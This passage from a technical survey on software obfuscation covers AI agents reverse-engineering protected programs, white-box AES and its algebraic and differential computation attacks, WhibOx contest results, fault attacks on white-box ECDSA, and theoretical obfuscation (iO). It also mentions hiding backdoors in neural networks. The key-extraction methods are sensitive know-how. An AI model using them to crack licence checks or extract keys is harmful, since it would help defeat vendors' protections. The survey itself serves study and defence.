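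Whether $6 per program is expensive also depends on the attacker's budget and how many programs they need to analyse. A company that analyses 10,000 suspicious files a day would spend $60,000 daily. Bob has only one program to crack, so his initial cost C in the earlier calculation could be $6 plus the time he spends checking the agent's work, and even a few copies could make the attack worthwhile. Elastic's researchers write that obfuscation remains a viable defence, but they mean against automated analysis in bulk.

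Program size has so far favoured the defender. The strongest agents in Doria and colleagues' study read quickly through almost the whole program and rarely went back, while the human analysts returned to the same functions repeatedly. The agents' approach works only if the code fits in the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. The researchers decompiled 4,000 real programs and compared their length with a context window of a million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. They found that 1.9% of Linux system programs and 39.1% of Windows applications were too large. Obfuscation also makes code longer, so a program that takes up 5% of the window would fill it if obfuscation made the code 20 times larger, although vendors usually protect only small parts of a program.

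Adding a lot of code may not stop an agent if the code is repetitive. In another experiment, Elastic's researchers scattered 20 pieces of the password check among 3,000 similar functions. All the functions ended with the same pattern of instructions, so the agent found the real path with a single search and solved the task in under 12 minutes for $2.56. The second version varied the pattern and added 91 idle functions to the real path. The agent spent 46 minutes and $8.83 on it, and gave the scrambled password as its answer.

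The last difference is what the attacker wants. Doria and colleagues gave points for understanding a program. In Elastic's test, the program never computed the password, so the agent had to understand the algorithm well enough to reverse it. Quarkslab's programs decrypted their own secrets, so an agent only had to find the right routine and run it. To defeat the licence check, Bob only needs to find and change one branch. None of these three tests of agents measured that kind of attack.

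Quarkslab proposes that a program that decrypts its own secrets should derive the key partly from details of the system it runs on. In an emulator the key would be wrong, and the program would return believable but false text instead of crashing. Quarkslab has not yet reported testing this design. It would probably work better for hidden text than for the licence check, because an agent can't easily tell whether the text is genuine, while Bob can see at once whether his expired copy runs.

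## White-box cryptography: hiding a key inside a program

Quarkslab's agents recovered hidden text by running a program's own decryption routine. White-box cryptography leaves this attack possible and is meant only to hide the key, so that someone who has the program can decrypt with the key but cannot learn it. In the film player example, Bob has paid to watch, so Alice loses little if he decrypts films on his own computer. She loses much more if he extracts the key and publishes it, because other people can then decrypt the films without her player.

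An ordinary program does not protect the key. Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) point out in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* that a debugger shows the key when the program uses it, and that malicious software can find it by searching memory for data that looks unusually random. They introduced the term "white-box" for attacks in which Bob can watch and alter every step of the calculation. In the usual black-box setting, he sees only inputs and outputs.

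### Turning AES into tables

Chow and colleagues applied their method to AES, the standard cipher for bulk data. In its most common version, AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time with a 16-byte key, from which it derives a separate key for each of its ten rounds. A typical round combines each byte with a byte of the round key by exclusive or (⊕), replaces each byte using a fixed public table called the S-box, rearranges the bytes, and mixes them in groups of four with a fixed linear formula.

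One giant table that listed the output for every possible input would hide the key perfectly, but it would take up about 5.4 × 10³⁹ bytes. Chow and colleagues approximate it with thousands of small tables. They first merge each key byte k with the S-box, S:

T(x) = S(x ⊕ k).

The program now contains the table T and no separate key. This alone does not protect k, because the S-box is public and Bob can try all 256 values of k until one produces T. The protector therefore also relabels the table's outputs with a secret encoding, and builds the next table to accept the new labels as input.

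A toy cipher on 2-bit values (0 to 3) shows the effect. Its key is 2, and the encoding g maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 3, 0, 1 and 2, respectively.

| Input x | S(x), public | T(x) = S(x ⊕ 2) | Stored in the program: g(T(x)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The values of T would reveal the key. T(0) is 0, and the S-box gives 0 only for the input 2, so 0 ⊕ k, and therefore k, must be 2. But the program stores only the last column. Suppose the cipher's next step is to flip the lowest bit. The protector builds a second table that removes the encoding g and flips the bit in a single lookup, so it turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 3, 2 and 1. For the input 1, the first table gives 1, which the second table turns into 3. The unprotected calculation also ends at 3, but it gets there from 2, the true intermediate value, which never appears in the protected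 program's memory.

Bob can't recover the key from the stored column alone. A key of 1, with an encoding that turns 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 2, 1, 0 and 3, would produce the same column, and every other key also has an encoding that produces it. Muir (2013) explains in *A Tutorial on White-box AES* that the same is true of the key-dependent tables in the real design. Each has at least 2³⁵⁴ possible constructions, and a single table is equally consistent with all 256 values of its key byte.

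The real design also needs tables for exclusive or, because the program has to perform it on encoded values. A table for two 4-bit values has 256 entries, whereas one for two 8-bit values would have 65,536, so the encodings work on only 4 bits at a time. A 4-bit encoding changes the values but not how often each occurs. For example, in the first row of the S-box, two of the leading hexadecimal digits occur four times each, one occurs twice and six occur once. Bob could recognise rows by these patterns, so Chow and colleagues first mix the bits with secret linear transformations, which later tables undo.

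The other layer deals with code lifting, in which Bob copies all the tables into his own program and uses them as one very large key. Alice's server scrambles the data with a secret transformation before sending it, and the tables' output is scrambled differently. Another part of the player removes the second scrambling. The tables alone don't perform ordinary AES, so Bob has to understand more of the player before he can use them.

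The tables take up 770,048 bytes, and each encryption requires 3,104 lookups. An ordinary table-based version needs 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations. Chow and colleagues suggest using the white-box version mainly to decrypt other keys, which takes far less time than decrypting a whole film.

### The algebraic attack

Two years later, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi at France Télécom found that an attacker can learn a great deal by combining tables that reveal nothing individually. Their attack, described in *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation* (2005), treats part of a round as a box with four encoded input bytes and four encoded output bytes.

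Bob fixes three of the input bytes, runs through all 256 values of the other, and records one of the output bytes. He then changes one of the fixed bytes and records again. Inside the box, this change only adds a constant β to the value that is about to receive its output encoding, Q. If T now stands for everything that happens to the varying byte before that point, the two recordings are

Q(T(x)) and Q(T(x) ⊕ β).

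Bob runs the first recording backwards and then the second forwards, which gives him a function that removes Q, adds β and applies Q again. T cancels out, along with the key and the input encoding.

In the toy cipher, the first recording is the stored column 3, 1, 0, 2. With β = 1, the second is 0, 2, 3, 1, which is the first with 3 and 0 swapped and 1 and 2 swapped. Bob now knows that the labels 3 and 0 stand for values that differ by β, although he knows nothing about the key.

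For AES, he collects these functions for all 256 values of β. From how they combine, he can work out Q except for an affine part (a linear mixing of the bits followed by exclusive or with a constant). He finds that part using the public coefficients of AES's mixing step. Once he knows the encodings on both sides, only S(x ⊕ k) is left, and he can work out the key byte. Billet and colleagues analyse three consecutive rounds to determine the order of the bytes. The whole attack takes at most 3 × 2²⁸ steps (about 805 million), which a PC can do in minutes, whereas trying every key would take up to 2¹²⁸.

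Later work made the attack cheaper still. In 2012, Ludo Tolhuizen cut the first stage to fewer than 2¹⁹ steps, so most of the remaining work lay in testing whether candidate functions were affine. The original test tried all 256 inputs for each candidate. Lepoint, Rivain and colleagues (2014), in *Two Attacks on a White-Box AES Implementation*, first check whether

f(3) = f(0) ⊕ f(1) ⊕ f(2).

Every affine function passes this check and nearly every wrong candidate fails it, so testing a wrong candidate takes fewer than five evaluations on average. The total fell to about 2²² steps, or 4 million. They also found a separate attack that takes a similar number of steps and uses inputs that produce the same internal value.

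The same paper examined a repair that Mohamed Karroumi had proposed in 2010. Karroumi estimated that the algebraic attack would take 2⁹³ steps against the repaired design. Lepoint and colleagues proved that this design was the same as the original, so the existing attacks worked on it unchanged. As of early 2023, every publicly known white-box version of a standard symmetric cipher had been broken. Muir cautions that such attacks exploit details of particular designs, and that nobody has proved a secure white-box AES impossible.

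### Finding the key in a recording

To use the algebraic attack, Bob has to know the design and find the right tables in the program. Companies often keep their designs secret, so this can take a lot of reverse engineering. Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2017) describe a way around this in *White-Box Cryptography*, an extended version of work from 2016. Their method, differential computation analysis, adapts an attack on smart cards that infers a key from small changes in the card's power consumption. Instead of measuring power, Bob records what the program does in memory:

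1. He runs the program on many random inputs and records the memory addresses it uses and the data it reads and writes.
2. He guesses one byte of the key and calculates, for each input, what one bit of S(x ⊕ k) would be if the guess were right.
3. He measures how strongly this predicted bit correlates with each point in the recordings.
4. He repeats this for all 256 guesses and keeps the one with the strongest correlation.

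A wrong guess gives predictions that mostly look unrelated to what the program did. Since Bob attacks each byte separately, he needs only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses for the whole key.

The encodings are meant to prevent this, but 4 bits are too few. Suppose only a random 4-bit encoding hides a value. For about 38% of such encodings, a given bit of the true value matches a given bit of the encoded value in exactly 8 of the 16 possible cases, so Bob learns nothing from that encoded bit. For the other 62%, the two bits match in at least 10 cases or at most 6, and Bob can detect this bias with enough recordings. He can also try each of the other encoded bits.

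In 2002, Chow and colleagues wrote that white-box access made typical smart-card attacks obsolete, since nobody would measure power if they could see the calculation. But a statistical method that picks out the relevant data turned out to be more convenient than seeing the whole calculation. Philippe Teuwen, one of the method's inventors, released the tools publicly. In a post on Insinuator, he demonstrates the method on a challenge program that had been online since 2007.

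Smart-card defences don't transfer well to white-box programs. Cards can mix fresh random numbers into each calculation, but Bos and Michiels note that a white-box attacker can disable the source of randomness. Random delays put the recordings out of step, but according to Teuwen's talk *Hiding your White-Box Designs is Not Enough*, an attacker can also record the instructions and use them to realign the recordings. Bob does need the true inputs or outputs to make his predictions, so scrambling them outside the tables should still hinder him.

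### The WhibOx contests

Since 2017, an occasional contest called WhibOx has let anyone submit a program with a hidden key and anyone else try to extract it. Designers publish their source code but don't have to explain it, and both sides may stay anonymous. The organisers' page for the first edition, *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (WhibOx, 2017), cites industry's growing interest in white-box cryptography and the difficulty of designing it securely.

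| Edition | Hidden key | Programs submitted | Longest survival | Unbroken at the close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94 | 28 days | 0 |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 51 days | 3, all broken later |
| 2021 | ECDSA | 97 | Under 2 days | 0 |
| 2024 | ECDSA | 47 | Almost 5 days | 0 |

Most programs were broken much sooner than the best one, and in 2017 only 13 of the 94 lasted more than a day. The limits were generous, allowing a program 20 megabytes of memory and a full second to run (WhibOx, 2019). A program's score grew with the square of its survival time, so for the same performance, lasting ten days earned a hundred times as much as lasting one. Three programs survived in 2019, but they had not all faced the same test, because many entries arrived just before the deadline.

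The task in 2021 and 2024 was ECDSA, a method for digital signatures, so the shorter times don't show that defenders got worse. ECDSA has a weakness that an attacker can exploit by altering the program. Each signature gives Bob one equation with two unknowns, the private key and a one-time number. Bauer (2022), in *Attacks against Whitebox ECDSA and Countermeasures*, describes how to get more equations by blanking out an instruction, which makes an intermediate value wrong by a fixed amount. The faulty signature for the same message gives a second equation but adds a third unknown, which depends on the error. If the same error occurs with a second message, Bob gets two more equations and only one new unknown, the second one-time number. He can then solve the four equations for the four unknowns, including the private key.

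This trick and close variants broke 39 of the 97 programs in 2021. It relies on the program using the same one-time number whenever it signs the same message, which the rules required that year. Bauer and a colleague automated the search for useful instructions and won the attackers' prize with 85 breaks, according to WhibOx (2021).

The 2024 rules allowed random one-time numbers, but every program was still broken. The final scores from WhibOx (2024) suggest that the two best teams broke each other's programs. An attacker who breaks a program earns the points it has built up. The top attacking team, mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, scored exactly as much as the winning design, by the company IDEMIA, and IDEMIA's attackers scored exactly as much as the German team's design. The 2024 edition is still the latest, and in 2026 the WhibOx website had a call for a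 host for the next one.

These results are easier to interpret than most tests of obfuscation. An attacker either has the key or doesn't, and anyone can check a claimed key by using it. Nobody has to judge whether recovered code is similar enough to the original or whether a complexity score means anything. Survival time is a rougher measure because it depends on how many skilled people try and when they start. The contest programs also stand alone, while a commercial player can scramble the data outside the tables and surround them with other protections, so it would probably take longer to break.

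### Renewal and binding to a device

Chow and colleagues thought it safe to assume that no permanent defence existed, and recommended replacing the software regularly so that each version has to resist attack only for a limited time. Their generator makes this easy, because it can produce a new set of tables from a key and fresh random numbers. Treff, in slides on the contest, describes a similar industry standard, in which "secure" roughly means not broken within a certain number of days, and the vendor replaces the program before then.

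Suppose a design takes five days to break and Alice replaces both the tables and the key every four days. Bob then gets only expired keys. But if he can reuse his tools to break the next version in an hour, he has a valid key for 95 of every 96 hours. Differential computation analysis makes this more likely because it can work on new tables without new reverse engineering. Alice has to change the key as well as the tables, since new tables don't help if Bob already knows the key inside them. Bob can also use an expired key to decrypt any film he saved that she encrypted with it.

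The other defence is to bind the software to a particular device, so that tables lifted from it won't work on another. This doesn't stop someone who has extracted the key, unless each device has its own key. With separate keys, Bob has to repeat the extraction for every device, which raises c, the cost per copy in the earlier calculation. How much it rises depends on how much of the attack he can automate.

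Some researchers have stopped trying to protect AES and instead design new ciphers for white-box use. Several of these ciphers rely on very large tables that are hard to compress, so Bob would have to copy a huge amount of data to use the cipher elsewhere. The tables then serve as the key, and hiding a short master key matters less. This helps against malware that quietly sends data from a customer's phone, but less against Bob, who has time to copy his own disk. Attacks that alter the running program remain a concern for these designs, and *On the Fault Injection Security of White-box Ciphers* (Alam, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) examines them.

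## What can be proved about obfuscation

The failures of white-box cryptography do not prove that its goal is impossible. To prove anything either way, cryptographers need an exact definition of a good obfuscator. They have shown that no obfuscator can meet the most demanding definition for all programs. Obfuscators can meet a weaker definition if certain mathematical problems are hard, but the known methods are far too slow to use.

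### The virtual black box

Block (2026), in *CS 594*, a university course on cryptography, gives two basic requirements. An obfuscator O has to run in polynomial time, and the obfuscated program O(P) has to give the same output as the original program P for every input. Virtual black-box obfuscation adds a requirement about secrecy. For every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every program P, the difference

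|Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(size of P) = 1]|

is negligible. Here Pr means probability, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ (roughly, the key length) grows. The attacker A gets the obfuscated code. The simulator S gets only the program's size and the right to send inputs to P and read the outputs.

In words, if Bob can work out a yes-or-no fact from the code, he could also work it out from queries alone. Alice's program would stay as secret as if it ran only on her own server, even though Bob had a copy at home.

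Even this ideal would not protect the trial program. The licence check has only 365 possible inputs, so Bob can try them all and learn that the program stops after day 229. He can also give it a false date.

### Two programs that defeat every obfuscator

In 2001, Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this definition for all programs. Their proof uses two small programs that share two secret random numbers, a and b, each of which could be 128 bits long:

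```
C(x):  if x equals a, return b; otherwise return 0

D(P):  run the program P on the input a;
       if the result is b, return 1; otherwise return 0
```

D has a fixed step limit, so it always finishes. The protector sets the limit high enough for an obfuscated copy of C to finish too.

Suppose Bob has obfuscated copies of C and D. He can run D with the code of C as its input without understanding either program, and D returns 1. If Alice had replaced C with a program Z that always returns 0, D would have returned 0. Bob can therefore tell from a single run whether he has C or Z.

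Someone limited to queries can't find this out. C returns 0 for every input except a, and each guess at a has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. D takes a program as input and returns 1 only if that program turns a into b, and a program written without knowledge of b has the same chance of doing so. After a million queries, the chance of success is still below 10⁻³². Bob therefore learns something from the code that no simulator can learn from queries, which violates the definition.

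Barak and colleagues then merged the two programs into one, with a switch that selects whether it behaves like C or like D. Bob sets the switch to D and gives the program a copy of itself with the switch fixed at C.

The proof doesn't depend on how the obfuscator works, because any program that computes the same function as C will make D return 1, however tangled its code. Barak and colleagues also constructed programs whose original source code can be reconstructed by anyone who holds any equivalent version, although querying the programs reveals practically nothing about the code.

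### From programs to circuits

Cryptographers usually work with circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. A circuit accepts inputs of one fixed length, and the obfuscated version of C may be too long to fit into D. Barak and colleagues got around this by letting Bob feed C to D one gate at a time. The new D holds a secret encryption key and does three things:

1. It gives out an encrypted copy of each bit of a.
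2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns the result in encrypted form.
3. Given encrypted bits that decrypt to b, it returns 1.

Suppose the first gate in the obfuscated C is an "and" that combines the first two bits of a, which are 1 and 0. Bob sends D the two encrypted bits and the word "and", and gets back an encrypted 0. All three encrypted values look random to him. He works through the rest of C in the same way until he has an encrypted copy of b, which he sends to D for the final test. Someone who can only query C can't see its gates, so the encrypted bits are useless to them.

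This version requires secure encryption, which exists if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but Barak and colleagues showed that a virtual black-box obfuscator for circuits could be used to build one. If such an obfuscator existed, the encryption that the proof needs to rule it out would therefore exist too.

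The impossibility also extends to obfuscators that turn ordinary circuits into quantum states, according to earlier work described in *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (Barhoush, Morimae and Movassagh, 2026). Under a standard assumption about quantum computers, it holds even when an attacker has only one copy of the state.

The theorem rules out a general method that works for every program, so a vendor who promises to hide everything about any program is promising something impossible. But it doesn't show that any particular useful program is impossible to protect, and a vendor could fairly object that nobody sells programs like C and D.

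### Programs that escape

Some simple programs do have virtual black-box obfuscations. One is a point function, which accepts one secret input and rejects all others, as a password check does. The obfuscated program can store a random number r and a hash of r and the password combined, then hash each attempt with r and compare the result to the stored hash. If the hash function behaves like a random function, Bob can use the stored hash only to test guesses, which he could also do with queries.

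If Elastic Security Labs' test program had stored such a hash instead of a scrambled password, the AI agent could have understood the algorithm and still had to guess among about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ passwords of eight printable characters. Alice would still have to protect the branch that follows the check, for example by using the password as a key that decrypts part of the program.

Compute-and-compare programs are more general. Such a program applies a function f to its input and releases a secret message z only if the result equals a target y:

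if f(x) = y, return z; otherwise return nothing.

In 2017, two groups of cryptographers showed how to obfuscate all programs of this kind. Their proofs assume that Bob can't predict y even if he knows f, and that a problem called learning with errors is hard.

C and D both fit this pattern. C compares its input with a and releases b. D runs the submitted program on a, compares the result with b and releases 1. An obfuscator can therefore hide either one alone. The guarantee fails when Bob has both, because D's function f contains a, and running C on a gives D's target b. The target is then no longer unpredictable, so the 2017 proofs don't apply.

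### A weaker promise

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). Take any two programs P₀ and P₁ that have the same size and compute the same function. For every efficient attacker A, the difference

|Pr[A(iO(P₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(P₁)) = 1]|

must be negligible. Bob may know both originals, but he can't tell which of them Alice obfuscated.

For the licence check, consider two versions:

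```
abort if day > 199 + 30
abort if day > 200 + 29
```

A trial that lasts 30 days from day 199 and one that lasts 29 days from day 200 both abort from day 230 onwards, and after iO, Bob can't tell which one he has. But iO doesn't hide the number 229, since Bob can find it by running the program. The definition of iO also gives no direct guarantee for a secret that every equivalent program would have to reveal.

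The date check has only 365 possible inputs, so Alice can get perfect iO without any cryptography. She replaces the code with a table of the 365 answers, and every equivalent program produces the same table. A program with a 128-bit input would need a table with 2¹²⁸ entries, so the difficulty is getting the same effect in polynomial time.

In 2007, Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum explained why iO can be called the "best possible" obfuscation. Suppose some other method, perhaps one that nobody has discovered, turns Alice's program P into a well-hidden version B. Alice doesn't have B, but she can pad P with useless instructions until it is as long as B. The padded P and B have the same size and compute the same function, so Bob can't distinguish iO(padded P) from iO(B). Anyone who had B could compute iO(B), so iO(B) reveals no more than B does. Since Bob can't tell the two apart, iO(padded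 P) also reveals no more than B does.

This compares iO with other methods but doesn't guarantee that any of them hides much. If every version of a program reveals its secret, as with the merged program in Barak and colleagues' proof, the obfuscated version does too. Alice also has to guess how much padding to add.

### How a weak promise becomes useful

Cryptographers get stronger results from iO by combining it with other tools. Let G be a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Say that G turns 128 bits into 256. Alice picks a secret seed s, computes y = G(s) and writes a program that accepts x only if G(x) = y. With iO, she can hide even the fact that the program accepts anything:

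1. Replace y with a truly random 256-bit string. Bob can't notice the change, because the output of G looks random.
2. At most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings are outputs of G, so a random y almost certainly has no seed. The changed program therefore rejects every input.
3. A program of the same length that simply always rejects now computes the same function, so iO makes the two indistinguishable.

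Bob therefore can't tell Alice's program from one that rejects everything. Cryptographers use similar arguments to build a wide range of tools from iO and one-way functions, and *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) describes iO as a "central hub" of cryptography. iO can also help attackers remove a watermark from a program, and related techniques can hide a backdoor in a neural network.

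iO doesn't by itself require hard problems to exist. If P equalled NP, an obfuscator could efficiently find the shortest program that computes a given function, choosing the first alphabetically if there were several. Programs that compute the same function would then have identical obfuscated versions, but most of the encryption that makes iO useful would also be breakable.

### From a candidate to a proof

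For twelve years, nobody had a plausible way to build iO, until Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate in 2013. Ragavan and colleagues note that it came without a proof that breaking it would require solving some other hard problem. The candidate relied on multilinear maps, which hide numbers but let anyone add them, multiply several of them together and test whether the result is zero. Attackers learned to combine the results of many zero tests into equations for the hidden numbers. Researchers proposed repairs and new designs, and further attacks broke many of these. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) warn in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption* that relying on the surviving designs of this type risks "security by obscurity", because nobody has reduced their security to a simply stated problem.

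Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai ended this cycle in 2021 with *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. They proved that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four problems are hard:

- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Alice publishes many linear equations in some secret numbers and adds a small error to each. Bob can't tell the results from random numbers.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields.** Most of the equations are exactly right, but a few are off by a completely random amount. With k secret numbers, the fraction of wrong equations is 1/k^δ for some constant δ above zero. If k is 10,000 and δ is ½, 1% are wrong.
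- **A local pseudorandom generator.** Some generator turns n random bits into n^(1+τ) bits that look random, for a constant τ above zero, although each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits, such as five.
- **Decision linear (DLIN).** In certain mathematical groups, anyone can raise an element to a secret power, but nobody can efficiently recover the power. Given u, v, h, u^x and v^y, Bob can't tell h^(x+y) from a random element.

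The groups in the last assumption come with a pairing, an operation that multiplies two hidden powers together, but only once.

Cryptographers had studied all four problems for purposes unrelated to iO. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN over Fp, DLIN, and PRGs in NC0* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2022) then removed the need for learning with errors. Ragavan and colleagues replaced the local generator with another version of LPN, in which each equation involves only a few of the secret numbers.

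### Multiplying hidden numbers

The construction starts with functional encryption, which lets Alice issue a key that reveals f(x) from an encrypted x and nothing else about x. Because a pairing multiplies only once, DLIN gives functional encryption only for formulas that multiply at most two hidden numbers together. Ordinary programs need longer products, so Jain and colleagues use LPN to get around this limit.

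Suppose Alice wants Bob to learn the product of 2, 3 and 4 without learning the three numbers. She picks a secret s = 5, multiplies it by the public numbers 1, 2 and 3, and adds the results to her three numbers. This gives 7, 13 and 19, which she publishes. The product she wants is

(7 − s)(13 − 2s)(19 − 3s) = 1729 − 786s + 119s² − 6s³ = 24.

Bob can calculate 1729, 786, 119 and 6 from the public numbers. If Alice hides s, s² and s³ as three separate values, the product of three hidden numbers becomes a sum that multiplies each hidden value only by a public number.

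One secret would be too easy to guess, so the real scheme uses many secrets, works modulo a large prime and adds the rare random errors of LPN. The errors hide the numbers but make a few results wrong. Alice therefore includes a compressed list of corrections, which Bob's computer unpacks by using the pairing to multiply hidden numbers two at a time.

The local generator supplies the randomness the scheme needs while keeping each formula short. Earlier results then turn the functional encryption into iO. The obfuscated program extends an encrypted input one bit at a time and must perform a new encryption at each step.

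### Subexponential security

Jain and colleagues need their problems to be harder than cryptographers usually require. For some constant c above zero, an attacker who takes 2^(k^c) steps, where k measures the size of the problem, must still have almost no chance of success. Cryptographers call this subexponential security.

The requirement comes from the security proofs. The general proofs show that two obfuscated programs look alike by switching from one to the other one input at a time. With n-bit inputs, that takes 2ⁿ switches, and each switch could give Bob a tiny advantage. The total advantage stays negligible only if k^c is larger than n. For 128-bit inputs, k must exceed 16,384 if c is ½, and 10²¹ if c is one tenth. The theorem still holds when c is small, but the k it requires makes the obfuscated program impractical to run.

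*How to use Polynomially-Hard iO* (Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to change a program on all its inputs at once. The paper uses this method to extend iO from circuits to programs with inputs of any length, without assuming that the iO for circuits has subexponential security. But Jain and colleagues' proof of iO for circuits still assumes subexponential security.

### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

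In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a well-known hypothesis with a similar name. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause involves three variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the background. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's algorithm takes about

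2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which mathematicians write as 2^o(n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion with an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs. The following month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary proof of 18 pages, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

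Breaking a cryptographic scheme is a search problem, and an attacker can turn any such search into a 3-SAT formula. Does the new algorithm therefore undermine iO?

The new algorithm doesn't contradict the assumptions behind iO, because they require less hardness than the hypothesis did. The hypothesis required 2^(cn) steps. Subexponential security requires only 2^(k^c), and the designer can make c as small as they like. In the best case for the attacker, attacking a problem of size k means solving a formula with k variables. The new algorithm's exponent is then k multiplied by log log k / √(log k), which exceeds k^c for every c below 1 once k is large enough. Ignoring constants, for k = 2¹⁰⁰ the algorithm reduces the exponent by about a third. To contradict security with c = 0.9, it would have to reduce the exponent more than a thousandfold. To rule out every c, an attacker would need an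 algorithm that takes only 2^(k^o(1)) steps. Fortnow doesn't discuss cryptography in his post, but he gives the same threshold for subexponential algorithms for all of NP and says the new result is nowhere near it.

For most schemes the attacker gains even less, because the formula needs extra variables for the steps of the calculation. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the gain disappears if a problem of size n needs about n log n variables. The exponent becomes roughly n√(log n) log log n, which is larger than n, so trying every possibility would be faster.

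The local generator assumption is the most directly exposed. Each output bit depends on only a few seed bits, so Bob can write the search for the seed as a formula with no extra variables. No local generator can now be called secure against attackers who take 2^(cn) steps for a fixed c, but Jain and colleagues did not assume security that strong.

LPN has always been weaker than that too. Bob can pick k equations at random and, if all of them are correct, solve for the secrets by ordinary algebra. With 10,000 secrets and 1% wrong equations, this works about once in 2¹⁴⁵ attempts, which is still impractical but far fewer than 2^10,000.

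The new algorithm also has no practical effect. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The algorithm's main lesson for iO may be about evidence. Cryptographers trust the assumptions behind iO because many people have failed to break them, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis had the same kind of support for 27 years.

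### Quantum computers and lattices

Jain and colleagues' scheme has a known weakness against quantum computers. On a large enough quantum computer, Shor's algorithm recovers x from u^x in polynomial time. Bob could use it to find x and y, add them and check whether the last element is h^(x+y). The DLIN assumption would then fail, and so would the iO guarantee that depends on it.

Researchers would therefore like to build iO from learning with errors, one of a family of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They know of no efficient quantum attack on the standard form of learning with errors. Hsieh and colleagues describe the design that most recent attempts share. Alice encrypts her program homomorphically, so Bob can compute with it while it stays encrypted. His answers are encrypted too, so Alice gives him a short hint that lets him decrypt them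 but is supposed to keep the program hidden.

The hint is dangerous because the secrecy of learning with errors depends entirely on the small errors. If Bob can work them out from the hint, he can subtract them and solve the equations exactly. Each proposal depended on its hint being harmless, and by 2025 researchers had found problems with all of the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Source of the problem | What researchers found |
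|---|---|---|
| Circular shielded randomness | Structure in the hint | Counterexample |
| Homomorphic pseudorandom LWE samples | Information about the errors | Counterexample |
| Subspace flooding | Structure in the hint | Attack |
| Private-coin evasive LWE | Information about the errors | Counterexample |

An attack breaks the assumption itself, whereas a counterexample is a particular scheme that would be secure if the assumption held but that an attacker can break. Other schemes of the same type might still be secure after a counterexample is found.

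In 2025, two groups tried to make the hints as random as possible. Hsieh and colleagues' hint looks like random numbers by itself, and combining it with the encrypted data in the obvious way gives Bob only a value he could already compute. They expect any attack to need a new technique. Cini, Lai and Woo (2025), in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, draw their hints from a public distribution and require only that decryption works correctly. Each design depends on a new assumption that few people have had time to attack.

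*Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* (Branco, Jain and Srinivasan, 2025) shows that, if learning with errors is subexponentially hard, obfuscating pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key, is enough to build quantum-resistant iO. Barhoush and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that nobody had built quantum-resistant iO from standard assumptions or shown that the usual kinds of proof could never do so.

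A result reported in November cast doubt on some lattice assumptions. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of learning with errors on structured lattices in quasi-polynomial time, which is far faster than 2^(k^c) for any c above zero. Schemes use structured lattices for efficiency. Anthropic reported no improved attack on unstructured lattices, and CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that mainstream systems based on them are secure. An iO scheme that needs only unstructured lattices would therefore avoid the new algorithm. NTRU, which Cini and colleagues use, normally has algebraic structure too, so it seems a natural next target for attack.

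### What it would cost

Nobody can yet use iO to protect a real program. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) trace much of the overhead to the last stage of earlier constructions, in which the obfuscated program has to perform a new encryption for every input bit. They replace these encryptions with matrix multiplications. In their June 2026 revision, they estimate that this makes the stage at least 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) times faster.

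The remaining decryption still takes an enormous amount of time. By the same estimates, the improved stage takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time, so the whole calculation takes more than 10³³ times as long as that stage. Even if the matrix multiplications took a billionth of a second, running the program once would take over 10²⁴ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ years.

Diamond iO's security is also less certain than that of Jain and colleagues' scheme. It depends on a new assumption, all-product LWE, and on a form of private-coin evasive LWE, the family of assumptions in which Hsieh and colleagues found counterexamples. For general programs, it also relies on an idealised model of pseudorandom functions.

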